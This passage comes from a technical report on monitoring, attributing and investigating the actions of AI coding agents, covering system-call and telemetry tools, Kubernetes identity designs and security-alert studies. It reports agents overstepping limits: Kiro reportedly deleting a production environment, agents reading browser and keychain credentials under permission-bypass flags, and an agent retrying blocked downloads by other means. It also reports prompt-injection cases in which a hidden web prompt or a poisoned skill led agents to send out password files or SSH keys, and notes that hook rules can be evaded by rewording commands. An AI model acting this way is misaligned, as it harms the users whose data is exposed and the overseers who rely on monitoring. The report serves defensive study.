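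Other probes record program starts, file opens and network connections by the agent and its descendants. AgentSight links these events to the model's replies by checking whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether a command, file name or address in the reply also appears in the system call. If the payment command ran on a Linux laptop, `kubectl` would descend from the agent and its arguments would match the tool call. The timing would match in auto mode, but probably not in manual mode, where a person needs longer than half a second to approve a command.

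A second language model reads the linked events and judges whether they fit the agent's task. In one test, an agent had to download and build a program. The program's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent followed it, reading the system file `/etc/passwd` and sending it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the session a high attack score, with the explanation that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

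Zheng and colleagues also used AgentSight to find faults that did not involve an attack. One agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments. In a team of six agents, some were waiting for others to release files. Each demonstration covers a single case. The paper describes only one attack and does not include a comparable set of harmless sessions, so it does not report a detection rate or a false positive rate.

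AgentSight's records would also need careful protection, because the captured prompts contain whatever the agent has read, including the database password. The tool has to find the encryption functions, so an agent with built-in encryption code may need a different probe. On the laptop, AgentSight can follow the payment command only as far as `kubectl`.

AgentSpy applies fixed rules instead of asking a second model to judge the record of the agent's activity. Bühler and colleagues point out that a model can give different answers about the same record, and that hostile text in the record can mislead it. AgentSpy runs the agent in a small virtual machine so that an attack can proceed without harming a real system. Its security test uses Falco with four groups of rules, which detect reading credentials, changing files outside the working folder, running programs from untrusted places or gaining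 privileges, and contacting hosts not on the task's allowlist.

Recording system calls can reveal behavior that the agent's own log misses, as one example in the paper shows. An attacker adds a line to a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a type of task, telling the agent to run `sync_cache.sh` before it reports. The agent's log contains one successful tool call, but the system calls show that the script opened the user's private SSH key and connected to an outside server.

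To test the rules, the researchers took five attacks from an existing collection, one each for data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and backdoors. They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for a total of 50 runs. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the malicious instruction. AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18 attacks and raised no alert in the 32 runs where no attack took place.

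All four misses were backdoors. The script added an attacker's address to a Git repository's settings, and the agent might later send code to that address. The change stayed within the working folder and didn't use the network, so no rule matched. A rule against adding addresses to a repository's settings would have caught it, but would also flag developers who add them for ordinary reasons.

The absence of false alarms is encouraging but doesn't show that AgentSpy would avoid them in production. The 32 clean runs are consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 9%, and they covered only five tasks, all of which an agent could complete inside its working folder. Debugging a payment service requires contacting a cluster and using a credential file, and running `kubectl` might trigger AgentSpy's rules for both. If the team exempted the cluster and the credential file, AgentSpy would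 raise no alert for the payment command.

Neither project settles how much this monitoring slows an agent down. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without, and found slowdowns of 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%. Bühler and colleagues made 12 comparisons, each between ten runs with monitoring and ten without, and found no significant difference. But the time an agent takes on the same task varies widely, with a standard deviation that ranged from 7% to 85% of the median. In 8 of the 12 comparisons, the monitored runs were faster, which monitoring can't explain. With that much variation, three runs are too few to establish a slowdown of a few percent, and ten can detect only large effects.

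### What the harness records

The harness has the developer's request, the tool call and the permission decision before any program starts. Claude Code can export records of these through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending monitoring data to a central system. The export is off until a user or administrator configures it.

For the payment command, Claude Code would produce at least two events. One of them, `tool_decision`, records whether the harness allowed the call and what decided it. In auto mode, the decision would be `accept`, the source would be `config`, and another field would show that the classifier allowed the call. If the developer had clicked "Yes" at a prompt, the source would be `user_temporary`. An investigator can therefore tell whether a person approved this particular command, which neither the audit log nor Falco records.

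A `tool_result` event follows when the command has finished. It gives the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took and how large the result was. If the harness refuses a call, the export contains a `tool_decision` event but no `tool_result`. Both events have a `tool_use_id`, which identifies the call, and a `prompt.id`, which connects all the events that followed from one user request.

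By default, these events show that the agent used its shell tool, but not which command it ran. Claude Code includes the command only if the administrator sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`, and it includes the text of the developer's request only with a separate setting. A third setting adds the output of commands to the exported traces. In the payment example, the third setting would copy the database password to the monitoring system.

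Claude Code's events can also make the laptop record more informative. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how Elastic's security team collects these events from the machines of the company's engineers. The team can match them to EDR records by time and host, so an analyst sees both the request that led to a command and the programs, files and connections that resulted. Niemi doesn't report how often this matching finds the right process.

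To use it in the payment example, the investigator would first work out when the command started, because `tool_result` records when it ended. If the event came at 14:03:11.602 and gives a duration of 745 milliseconds, the tool call began at 14:03:10.857. The EDR product recorded `kubectl` with the same arguments 53 milliseconds after that. Claude Code's events don't name the machine by default, so administrators who want to match by host have to add the name to each machine's settings.

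Tracing, an optional feature of the export, can link a tool call exactly to the records of the programs it runs. When tracing is on, Claude Code gives each shell command an environment variable named `TRACEPARENT`, which identifies the tool call. A program that reads this variable can attach its own records to the same trace. The Kubernetes audit event has no field for the identifier, so an investigator would still have to match the exec request to the tool call by time, user, pod and command.

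These records are limited because they depend on the agent's program and its settings. Unless an administrator has fixed the setting centrally, a developer or a settings file in a code repository can turn off the event export. An attacker could therefore publish a repository with a line that disables the agent's log. A script run by the agent also appears as a single tool call, whatever it does, and an intruder who uses `kubectl` directly produces no tool events.

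### Testing a tool call before it runs

A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in its loop. Claude Code's `PreToolUse` hook runs before a tool call and receives the call's details as structured text. Anthropic explains that the hook can return "deny" to block the call. According to *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a guide on a personal blog, this works even when the user started the agent with the permission-bypass flag. Hooks receive the same `tool_use_id` as the exported events, so an investigator can match hook records to events without relying on timestamps.

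Prempti uses such a hook to apply Falco rules to tool calls. The Falco project introduced it as an experiment on 12 May 2026, according to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco. Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* explains that the hook passes each call to a program that forwards it to Falco's rule engine. Falco checks the tool's name, the command, the file path and the agent's working folder. It returns one of three verdicts: allow the call, deny it and give the agent the reason, or ask the user.

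Prempti enforces these verdicts in guardrails mode, which is the default. In monitor mode, it records them and lets every call proceed. Grasso recommends starting in monitor mode for a few sessions to see what the agent does and adjust the rules before they can block anything. He does not report how many harmful calls the rules catch or how many harmless ones they interrupt.

Prempti's default rules cover six areas, including access to sensitive files, destructive commands and attempts to turn off the agent's sandbox. None mentions Kubernetes, so a team would probably have to write its own rule for the payment command. The rule could require the developer's approval for any shell command that contains `kubectl exec`. The developer would then see the request before the password reached the prompt, while a Falco alert from the node would come too late to prevent the exposure. Prempti also runs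 on macOS and Windows, because it doesn't need kernel access.

Matching the text of a command is fragile. `kubectl -n payments exec payments-api -- sh -c env` does the same thing, but the rule would not match because `kubectl` and `exec` are no longer next to each other. Prempti's published example has a similar problem. Grasso's rule against sending downloaded text to a shell looks for `| bash` with a space, and the longer version that CNCF prints adds `|bash` without one. An agent can get past a rule like this without trying to, because models write the same command in many ways.

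Grasso also notes that Prempti checks the call the agent declares, not the system calls that result. If an agent writes, compiles and runs a program, Prempti checks the compile command and the new program's name, but not what the program does. He describes Prempti as a policy layer, not a sandbox, and warns that a determined agent could find a way around the hook. At launch, Prempti supported only Claude Code, so it kept no records of what Codex or Cursor did.

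The table compares the three layers of records for an action like the payment command.

| Layer | What it records | What it misses | Produced by the agent's own program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes audit log | The login, source address, pod and command in an exec request | Activity on the laptop, commands typed into an open shell, output, and access that bypasses the API server | No |
| System-call monitor, such as Falco | Program starts, file opens and connections on its own machine, including those made by scripts | The developer's request, the approval decision, shell built-ins, and ancestry across machines | No |
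| Tool-call records, from telemetry or hooks | The tool call, the session and, in telemetry, the permission decision; the command and request if the settings include them | What scripts and child programs do, and anything done without the agent | Yes |

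## Working out whether a person or an agent acted

The audit event for the payment command contains the login `dana@example.com`, which belongs to Dana, the developer in the example. The login would be the same whether Dana, her agent or an intruder with her credentials had run the command.

An investigator can sometimes establish that the agent acted, rather than Dana, by tracing the `kubectl` command back to the agent on Dana's laptop. A company can make this easier by giving the agent its own login, so that the audit log distinguishes the agent's actions from Dana's. This helps less if the agent can still use someone else's login.

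### Why asking the account's owner may not help

An analyst often starts by asking the account's owner, "Did you do this?" Dana could honestly say no. She asked her agent to find the cause of the payment errors and may never have seen the command, because the harness runs commands without approval in auto mode. She would also say no if an intruder had used her login.

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from NIST, the US standards institute, warns that an agent running under a local user account can impersonate the user and act without the user's full understanding or consent. NIST argues that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who carried out an action.

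If the analyst wrongly takes Dana's "no" as a sign that her login was stolen, they may revoke it in the middle of an outage. The analyst can learn more by asking whether an agent was running at 14:03, and on which machine, and then looking for the command in that session's records. Even a record that Dana clicked "Yes" would show only that she approved the command, not that she read it.

The user-agent string, which the client sets, is only a hint. If the agent writes a Python script that calls the API server instead of running `kubectl`, the string will probably change, and an analyst may notice that Dana's account has never used that program. But engineers write scripts too, and an intruder can copy Dana's usual string.

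### Amazon's Kiro outage

A dispute over an outage at Amazon shows what can remain unclear when an agent works with an engineer's access. In December 2025, an interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, what they are spending. On 20 February 2026, Reuters summarised a Financial Times report that cited people familiar with the matter and blamed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Amazon published a rebuttal.

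| Point | Financial Times, as summarised by Reuters | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: a misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool or a manual action |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | A system that customers use | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries about it |
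| Other outages | A second outage also involved Amazon's AI tools | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

Amazon's statement doesn't mention the reported deletion. In The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, an AWS spokesperson says that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless the user has configured it differently.

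Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, gives a much more detailed account. It says Kiro had the engineer's operator-level access and no identity of its own, and that no confirmation prompt appeared before the deletion. It also quotes the engineer's request and describes how Kiro compared its options. None of these details are in Amazon's statement, so they are weaker evidence than the points on which Amazon and the newspaper agree.

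Both explanations could be true. The role could have allowed a deletion that it should have blocked, and Kiro could have chosen to delete. If Kiro used the engineer's role, as Docker describes, the cloud provider's log would attribute the deletion to that role whether the agent or the engineer chose it. Kiro's own records could show whether the agent requested the deletion, whether anyone approved it, and whether someone had turned off the default approval step. Amazon's statement includes no such records, so an outsider can't tell whether the engineer approved a bad plan or never saw it.

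Amazon responded by requiring peer review for production access. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. Docker recommends a narrower identity for each task. In its hypothetical version of the Kiro case, which it did not test, the agent investigates with a read-only credential. A proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential to each request, so the agent never holds it. The proxy also logs which connections it allowed or refused in that sandbox.

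### Four ways to set up the login

A company can give an agent several kinds of login to a Kubernetes cluster. The table shows the identity fields of the audit event for the payment command under four of them, assuming each account has permission to enter the pod. The pod, command and time would be the same in every case. The service account names are invented.

| Arrangement | `user` | `impersonatedUser` | What the event leaves open |
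|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own login | `dana@example.com` | Absent | Whether Dana, her agent or an intruder acted |
| A service account shared by several tools | `system:serviceaccount:tools:automation` | Absent | Which tool acted, and for whom |
| A service account for each agent | `system:serviceaccount:agents:payments-debugger` | Absent | Who gave the agent its task |
| An agent identity that also names the person | `system:serviceaccount:agents:payments-debugger` | `dana@example.com` | Whether Dana asked for this command |

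The shared service account can be harder to investigate than Dana's own login. If a deployment script, a monitoring tool and two agents all use `automation`, the event doesn't identify a person to ask. The source address may narrow the search, but not if all four run on the same machine.

Giving each agent its own service account solves this problem and gives administrators more control. For example, an administrator can leave `pods/exec` out of the agent's role and keep it in Dana's. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Narasimha adds a policy that applies only to service accounts in a namespace called `agents`. The API server then refuses any request from these accounts to delete a workload or scale it to zero, even if their roles would allow it.

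The drawback is that the record no longer identifies the person. *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?* (Ellin, 2026) describes the same problem in AWS, where the activity log, CloudTrail, may record an action under a name such as `agentcore-bot` without showing who asked for it. Ellin's employer, Teleport, sells a product to fix this, but the problem follows from how the arrangement works. If five engineers use one debugging agent, its account name can't show whose request led it into the payment pod.

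A dedicated account also has the limit that its absence from an event isn't reliable evidence that a person acted. An event that contains `payments-debugger` shows that someone or something used the agent's credential, most likely the agent. But an event that contains `dana@example.com` could still come from an agent on Dana's laptop using her login. NIST warns that even an agent with tightly limited access may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more. The company can treat Dana's name as evidence that she acted only if it runs the agent where it can't reach her credentials.

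### Recording both the agent and the person

Kubernetes can record both the agent's name and the person's through impersonation. The agent logs in with its own service account and asks to act as Dana, for example by adding `--as=dana@example.com` to the `kubectl` command. The API server first checks whether the agent's account may impersonate Dana. If so, it checks whether Dana may enter the pod.

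Narasimha recommends a narrow rule on whom each agent may impersonate. This matters for attribution as well as access, because the agent supplies the name of the person it impersonates. Suppose the debugging agent may impersonate any of the five engineers, and an attacker hijacks it through a planted log line. The agent could then act as whichever engineer has the widest access, and the audit log would show that engineer as the person behind the request. The engineer's name in the log is the agent's claim about whom it is working for, and a team would need the session record to confirm it.

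Impersonation can also undo some of the benefits of a separate account. The API server checks the command against Dana's permissions, not the agent's, so leaving `pods/exec` out of the agent's role doesn't stop the agent from entering a pod as Dana. Policies that select requests by the agent's account name, such as Narasimha's rule against deleting workloads, may also fail to match because the API server treats the request as Dana's. A team that uses both impersonation and such policies should send a forbidden request through impersonation and check that the policy still blocks it.

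Narasimha's other method, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, avoids some of these problems. A gateway between the agent and its tools exchanges Dana's token for a more limited one that names Dana as the subject and the agent as the actor. The tool then allows only actions that both Dana and the agent are permitted to take. The agent can't name another engineer without that engineer's token.

In Narasimha's full design, agents have no network connection to the API server, and separate tool servers make requests for them. If a tool server logs in with its own service account and doesn't use impersonation, the audit event records the tool server as the requester, so an investigator would need the gateway's log to learn which agent and person were behind the request.

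Narasimha's design is only a proposal, but the mechanisms it combines already exist. Kubernetes supports service accounts and impersonation, and token exchange has been a published internet standard since 2020. Narasimha rates how well each part of the design counters each threat, including untraceable actions, but the ratings are based on analysis, not tests. The paper also proposes four experiments to measure attack success, whether each layer holds without the others, delays, and the burden of approvals, but none would measure how often the logs identify the right actor.

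### Credentials that expire

A dedicated account identifies an agent only as reliably as its credential does. NIST points out that an API key or bearer token does not prove who is presenting it. If an intruder copies the token for `payments-debugger`, the audit log will record anything the intruder does with it under the agent's name.

A token that expires after 15 minutes limits how long this can last, but doesn't make the log more accurate during those 15 minutes. NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the client. The client must prove with each request that it has the key, so a copied token is useless without the key. This protects against a token leaked in a log, but not against an intruder who controls the agent's machine and can use the key there. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens in September.

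Short-lived credentials can also help with attribution if a company issues them separately for each task. Suppose Dana starts an agent on a task at 14:02, and the credential system creates a 15-minute login for that task and records her name. An investigator who sees the login in the audit log at 14:03 can look up the task and the person. A permanent login would cover every task the agent had ever done, so the investigator couldn't use the login alone to identify either one.

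InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes a design in which Vault, a program that stores and hands out secrets, issues limited, short-lived credentials. The design isolates agent workloads as Kubernetes Jobs, which run a task to completion, and moves agents through four phases of trust, from "shadow mode" to autonomous operation. In shadow mode, an agent typically proposes actions without carrying them out. If the agent has its own identity during this phase, an analyst can treat any production change under its name as suspicious without knowing its task. If the agent shares an engineer's login, the same change looks like the engineer's work.

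InfoQ calls these patterns "production-tested", a stronger claim than Narasimha makes for his design. Use in production shows that a design can run, but it doesn't show how reliably the design's records distinguish agents' actions from people's.

### How AWS and GitHub mark agent activity

A service can also mark requests that come from an agent, even if the agent uses a person's credentials. AWS does this for agents that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to outside tools. Programs that offer tools this way are called MCP servers, and AWS runs several, including one for EKS, its managed Kubernetes service.

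When an agent sends a request through one of these servers, the server adds two labels before forwarding it to the AWS service. As AWS explains, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for any request that came through an AWS-managed MCP server, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` identifies which one. Administrators can use these labels in access policies, for example to let Dana delete stored files herself but refuse the same deletion when it arrives through an MCP server.

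CloudTrail records calls to the AWS MCP Server as events of type `AwsMcpEvent`. According to AWS, each event has a session identifier and an exact copy of the request's parameters. When an agent signs in through OAuth, its later API calls also carry an identifier that links them to that sign-in. CloudTrail omits the tool-name prefix that the agent's own program displays, logging `aws___retrieve_skill` as `retrieve_skill`, so an investigator should search for the shorter name. AWS's example is a data event, which CloudTrail normally records only if an administrator turns on data events, so a team should make a test call and check that it appears.

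The labels show the route that a request took, although AWS presents them as a way to distinguish AI-driven actions from human ones. A coding agent with a shell can run the ordinary AWS command-line program with Dana's credentials, and that request gets no label because it doesn't pass through an MCP server. A policy that blocks only the labelled route could make attribution harder, because the agent may turn to the command line after a refusal. The payment command would also have no label, because `kubectl exec` goes straight to the cluster's API server.

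GitHub marks its own Copilot agents more directly. Its *Audit log events for agents* lists the fields `actor_is_agent`, which is true for every agent event, and `agent_session_id`, which appears when an agent session produced the event. Company administrators can search the last 180 days of this activity with the filter `actor:Copilot`. They can also filter sessions by agent and by the user who started them, as GitHub's *Monitor agentic activity* describes.

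Since March 2026, each commit (a saved set of changes) by the Copilot coding agent has included a link to its session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. The commit also shows who started the task, so a reviewer who finds a dangerous change can identify that person and read the agent's record of why it made the change. This is similar to the fourth arrangement in the Kubernetes table, but it also identifies the session.

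The markers depend on GitHub knowing that an agent is at work. If Claude Code on Dana's laptop uploads a change with her credentials, GitHub has only those credentials to identify who acted. GitHub's audit log also leaves out the prompts that users send to Copilot on their own machines, according to Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of*. In July 2026, GitHub began a public preview of a separate feed that includes prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot in several code editors. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) says that an administrator must enable the feed and can send it to their company's security monitoring system.

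### NIST's work on a common standard

AWS labels requests that come through a particular route, GitHub labels its own agents, and Kubernetes has a general field for impersonation. Investigators working across all three have to reconcile these records by hand. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is working on guidance for applying common identity standards to agents, and software development and deployment is one possible use case.

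The project began in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes studying how access systems can tell agents from people, how to link an agent to the user who delegated a task, and how to log the agent's actions under its own identity. The standards it considers include OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running software cryptographic identities. The initial project covers agents inside a company, where the company controls both the agents and the systems they use, and excludes external agents from untrusted sources.

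In the paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public several questions that matter for the payment command, but did not answer them. They asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, how a company can connect an agent's action to a person's authorisation in a way that neither can later deny, and how it can make the agent's log resistant to tampering.

NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) on 27 October 2026. More than 600 responses to the concept paper helped shape its ten tenets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under the tenets, each agent has its own identity, which a company can trace to whoever launched it. The agent gets minimal, temporary access and cannot alter the record of its actions. An agent in the payment pod would therefore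 not use Dana's login, and the record would identify both her and the agent.

According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all of the tenets. The project is meant to produce demonstrations and then a practice guide with working examples. Its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project's status as soliciting comments. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.

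## Why agent activity resembles an attack, and what separates the two

Even when a security team can correctly identify the agent from the records, it still has to decide whether the agent's action was harmful. Monitoring products mostly do this by comparing behaviour with known attack methods, and an agent repairing a fault uses many of the same methods. It reads password files, downloads programs, opens shells and tries something else when a command fails. In the summer of 2026, two security companies published counts of the resulting alerts.

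### What Sophos blocked on Windows machines

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days in June 2026 on Windows machines that run the company's endpoint protection. The analysts looked at programs that an AI agent had started, directly or through other programs, and sorted each detection rule match by tactic, meaning the goal the action would serve in an attack. Most of the tactics come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Some of the rules block an action, while others silently record it.

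| Tactic | Share of blocking matches | Share of silent matches |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access (obtaining passwords and keys) | 56.2% | 10% or less |
| Execution (running code) | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion (avoiding detection) | 4.1% or less | 38.5% |
| Command and control (communicating with a compromised machine) | 4.1% or less | 34.0% |

Sophos counted unique machines, so one agent repeating a blocked command all day could not dominate the results. But it doesn't report how many machines ran agents or how many triggered a rule. Its percentages describe the mix of activity its rules caught, so the 56.2% doesn't mean that over half of the machines with agents had a credential alert. The Hacker News also notes that the data cover one vendor's customers, not the whole industry.

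The credential rule with the most matches detects programs that use a Windows function to decrypt the passwords and other private data saved in a browser. One cause of these matches was GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents. When Claude Code used GStack's skill for operating a browser, it ran a PowerShell command that decrypted browser data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but still thinks blocking it was correct.

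In another, less clear case, Claude Code, running with its permission-bypass flag, closed the browser and ran a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials. It also listed the credentials held by Windows. Sophos writes that this would be enough to get an analyst on a call, but does not say what the user had asked for. In a third case, Cursor tried to write a script to the Windows startup folder. Sophos could not determine what the script was for.

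Codex produced the clearest example of a harmless task that looked like an attack. It was trying to download a genuine Python installer from python.org:

| Time | Codex's command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47:35 | Download with `certutil` | Blocked |
| 06:47:36 | Same download, saved to a different place | Blocked |
| 06:57:44 | Several more variations with `certutil` | Blocked |
| 06:57:47 | Download with `bitsadmin` | Blocked by a different rule |

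Both programs come with Windows and can download files, so attackers often use them instead of bringing their own tools. Sophos notes that switching methods after a block used to distinguish an active attacker from a simple script. A coding agent also switches methods, because its loop continues after a command is blocked. Blocking an agent can therefore trigger more alerts, each for a different technique, which makes its activity look even more like an intruder's.

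### Seventy-three thousand alerts at Intezer's customers

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reports a larger count from Intezer, which sells automated alert handling. Of the 16.9 million alerts Intezer reviewed, about 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. Intezer sorted these into three groups. The approximate numbers below are calculated from its percentages.

| Group | Share | Approximate number | Examples |
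|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 | A rule for ransomware matched the genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop program |
| Unsafe use, with no attacker | 5.8% | 4,200 | An agent copied every password in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file to read one token |
| Real attacks | 0.02% | 15 | Phishing emails that used the names of AI companies |

None of the real attacks Intezer found involved a hijacked agent or a compromise caused by an organisation's own agent, so the 0.02% figure does not measure how often agents are hijacked. The phishing emails counted as AI-related because they mentioned companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or their products. The 73,000 alerts also include some that had little to do with coding agents, such as employees connecting ChatGPT to their work accounts.

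Intezer labelled the alerts itself, and Fishbein does not describe any outside check. Some labels are debatable. In one case, Cursor copied the memory of a Windows process with a technique that attackers use to steal passwords. Fishbein lists this under real attacks but says it was probably an attempt at debugging, which fits Intezer's definition of unsafe use. She also calls permission-bypass flags both the main risk and the largest source of false positives. The smallest group has only about 15 alerts, so relabelling a few would change its size considerably.

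Intezer's automated system rated only 79.8% of the AI-related alerts as benign, while the company's researchers later classified 94.1% as noise. The system closed 81.7% of the alerts without showing them to an analyst and escalated 5.4% to a person. Fishbein doesn't say how much of the later classification people did by hand. If they relied largely on the same automated evidence, they could have repeated the system's mistakes.

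A more serious gap is that the study covers only activity that triggered an alert. An agent that followed planted instructions and sent a file over an ordinary encrypted connection might not have triggered one. The results are good evidence that existing rules often flag harmless agent activity, but they can't show how often agents are hijacked.

Fishbein also reports that, for the detections agents trigger most, 77% to 99% of alerts were benign, and calls these shares "false-positive rates". Calculating the false positive rate as defined here would also require the number of harmless actions that raised no alert, which Intezer does not report.

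The study gives two figures for the growth in alerts. The first is a rise of 685% between February and June 2026, to 7.85 times the February level, which averages 67% a month. The second is an 18-fold rise "in six months", with no dates. This is plausible over a longer period, since growth of 67% a month would produce a 13-fold rise after five monthly increases and a 22-fold rise after six. But Fishbein chose February to June because reporting was stable across regions in those months, so a longer period would include less comparable data.

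The 685% figure is therefore the safer one, although Fishbein uses it for both the number of AI-related alerts and their share of all alerts. Both can be right only if the total stayed about the same. Intezer also appears to have added customers during the study, which could raise the number of alerts even if no customer used agents more.

### A public tunnel from a developer's Mac

Elastic describes a case in which its analysts had far more evidence than a single alert and still could not be certain. On 23 July 2026, they noticed Claude Code activity on a developer's Mac through a connection to a web domain with a poor reputation and, separately, through a group of behaviour alerts, including one for an AI tool that had installed something to run persistently.

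The case centred on a tunnel, which makes a program on a laptop reachable from the internet. The laptop opens an outbound connection to a tunnel provider, which issues a public web address and forwards visitors' requests back through the connection. Because the laptop starts the connection, the firewall doesn't need an open inbound port. Developers use tunnels to share unfinished work, but attackers also use them to keep access to a machine.

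The analysts reconstructed four main steps, each with two possible explanations.

| What the records contained | Why it looked like an attack | The ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A shell started by Claude Code requested a login page at a tunnel address until it responded, then logged in and downloaded spending figures | The repeated requests resembled malware contacting its operator, and the password was visible in the command | The agent was testing the developer's own application through its public address |
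| The session started Cloudflare's tunnel program | It gave outsiders a way into the laptop | The developer wanted to reach a dashboard remotely |
| The session installed launch items, which macOS starts automatically, for the tunnel and for a program that checked it | Attackers install launch items to keep access after a restart | The dashboard was supposed to stay online |
| The session searched for running processes | An intruder might be looking for security software | The agent was checking that the application was running |

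Several details favour the ordinary explanation. The session published a service from the laptop and then visited its login and summary pages at the public address, as a developer would when testing it. The launch items had names from a single application family, such as "server" and "watchdog". The tunnel providers were well-known free services, so a poor reputation score could reflect misuse by other customers.

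Elastic concludes that these records could reflect either remote administration of a local dashboard or something more serious, and advises analysts to write down both explanations. Its account doesn't include the developer's request to the agent or any explanation from the developer. Either might have shown which explanation was right, as might confirmation of who owned the application and its password.

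Even if the ordinary explanation is correct, the agent created security problems by exposing an administrative application to the internet and putting a password in a command that the monitoring software recorded. The session also used a permission-bypass setting, so the developer may not have approved each step. Elastic therefore recommends that tunnels and launch items keep triggering prominent alerts even when a trusted coding agent created them.

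### What defenders saw when attackers used agents

An attacker can run the same agent program as a developer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

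Anthropic observed this activity through the requests sent to its model. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations a second, which no person could have directed one at a time. Individual requests were less revealing because the attackers divided the operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually led to the operation's detection.

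The targeted organisations could not see those requests. The group relied mainly on standard open-source testing tools, so a target's own logs would have contained familiar scans, logins and database queries. Anthropic published no logs from the targets, and outsiders can't check its estimate of the agent's share of the work. Anthropic can see only how its own models are used, so it would have missed any part of the operation that used another company's models.

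Attackers can also use an agent that a developer has already installed. In *Commanding attention*, Griggs tested this for Red Canary, a security monitoring company. Griggs modeled the test on s1ngularity, an attack through npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. The attacker's prompt told coding agents to search developers' computers for cryptocurrency wallets and keys and list their locations.

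Griggs had Claude Code create a harmless file on a Linux machine in three ways, while Red Canary's monitor recorded the results:

- With its built-in file tool, the agent's own process created the file.
- With an MCP server on the same machine, a Python program created it, and process ancestry linked that program to the agent.
- With an MCP server on another machine, the agent's machine recorded only an outbound connection. The file appeared on the other machine, with nothing in its process ancestry to identify the agent.

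Griggs concludes that there is "nothing special" about these tools in the monitoring data. The test did not include an attack, so it can't show how often a monitor would detect one, but its results suggest that an analyst would see similar processes whether the prompt came from the developer or an attacker. Griggs notes that Claude Code and Gemini CLI store users' prompts in local files, which security teams can collect. Those files might reveal a prompt that the developer never wrote.

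Sysdig's researchers had a view from inside the attacked systems. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes an intrusion on 10 May 2026 that began with a flaw in marimo, a program for interactive Python notebooks. The attacker took cloud credentials from the machine, used them to obtain an SSH key, and copied an internal database through another server. Clark considers it the first intrusion driven by an AI agent that Sysdig has recorded, and bases this on four features of the commands on that server:

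- The attacker requested database tables by name, although nothing on the server identified the application that used them.
- One group of commands began with a comment in Chinese that means "See what else we can do".
- The commands put separators between results, shortened long output and discarded error messages, which suggests that a program would read the results.
- Information from one command's output, such as the database password, appeared in later commands.

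Some of these features are more convincing than others. The attacker had requested a list of the tables eight seconds before copying the first one, so the table name may have come from that list rather than a guess. The formatting points to an agent but doesn't show that it was hostile, because a developer's agent might format its debugging commands the same way. The comment and the reuse of earlier results are better evidence that a model was choosing commands as the session went on. Clark says the attack took less than an hour, but the published timeline runs for almost 69 minutes.

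A second intrusion is closer to the payment example. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack on 29 May that began with the same flaw. This time the agent was inside a Kubernetes pod, where it found the pod's service account token. It used the token to retrieve the Secrets in its namespace, including a database password, from the API server.

If this happened in the `payments-api` pod, the audit log would contain requests for Secrets under the pod's service account. It would not contain Dana's login or an exec request, so Elastic's rule for `kubectl exec` would not match. The requests could still stand out because a payment service's activity is predictable, unlike a coding agent's. If the service had never listed Secrets before, the team would have good reason to suspect an intrusion.

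Sysdig also attributes a ransomware attack in late June 2026 to an agent, because the attack code contained explanations of the reasoning behind it and the choice of targets. CyberScoop reports that the agent did not carry out every step. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) takes a calmer view of the case than the headlines about it. Such attacks often used familiar techniques. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, Elastic found that AI agents had used a conventional intrusion path.

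### Testing the signals of an agent

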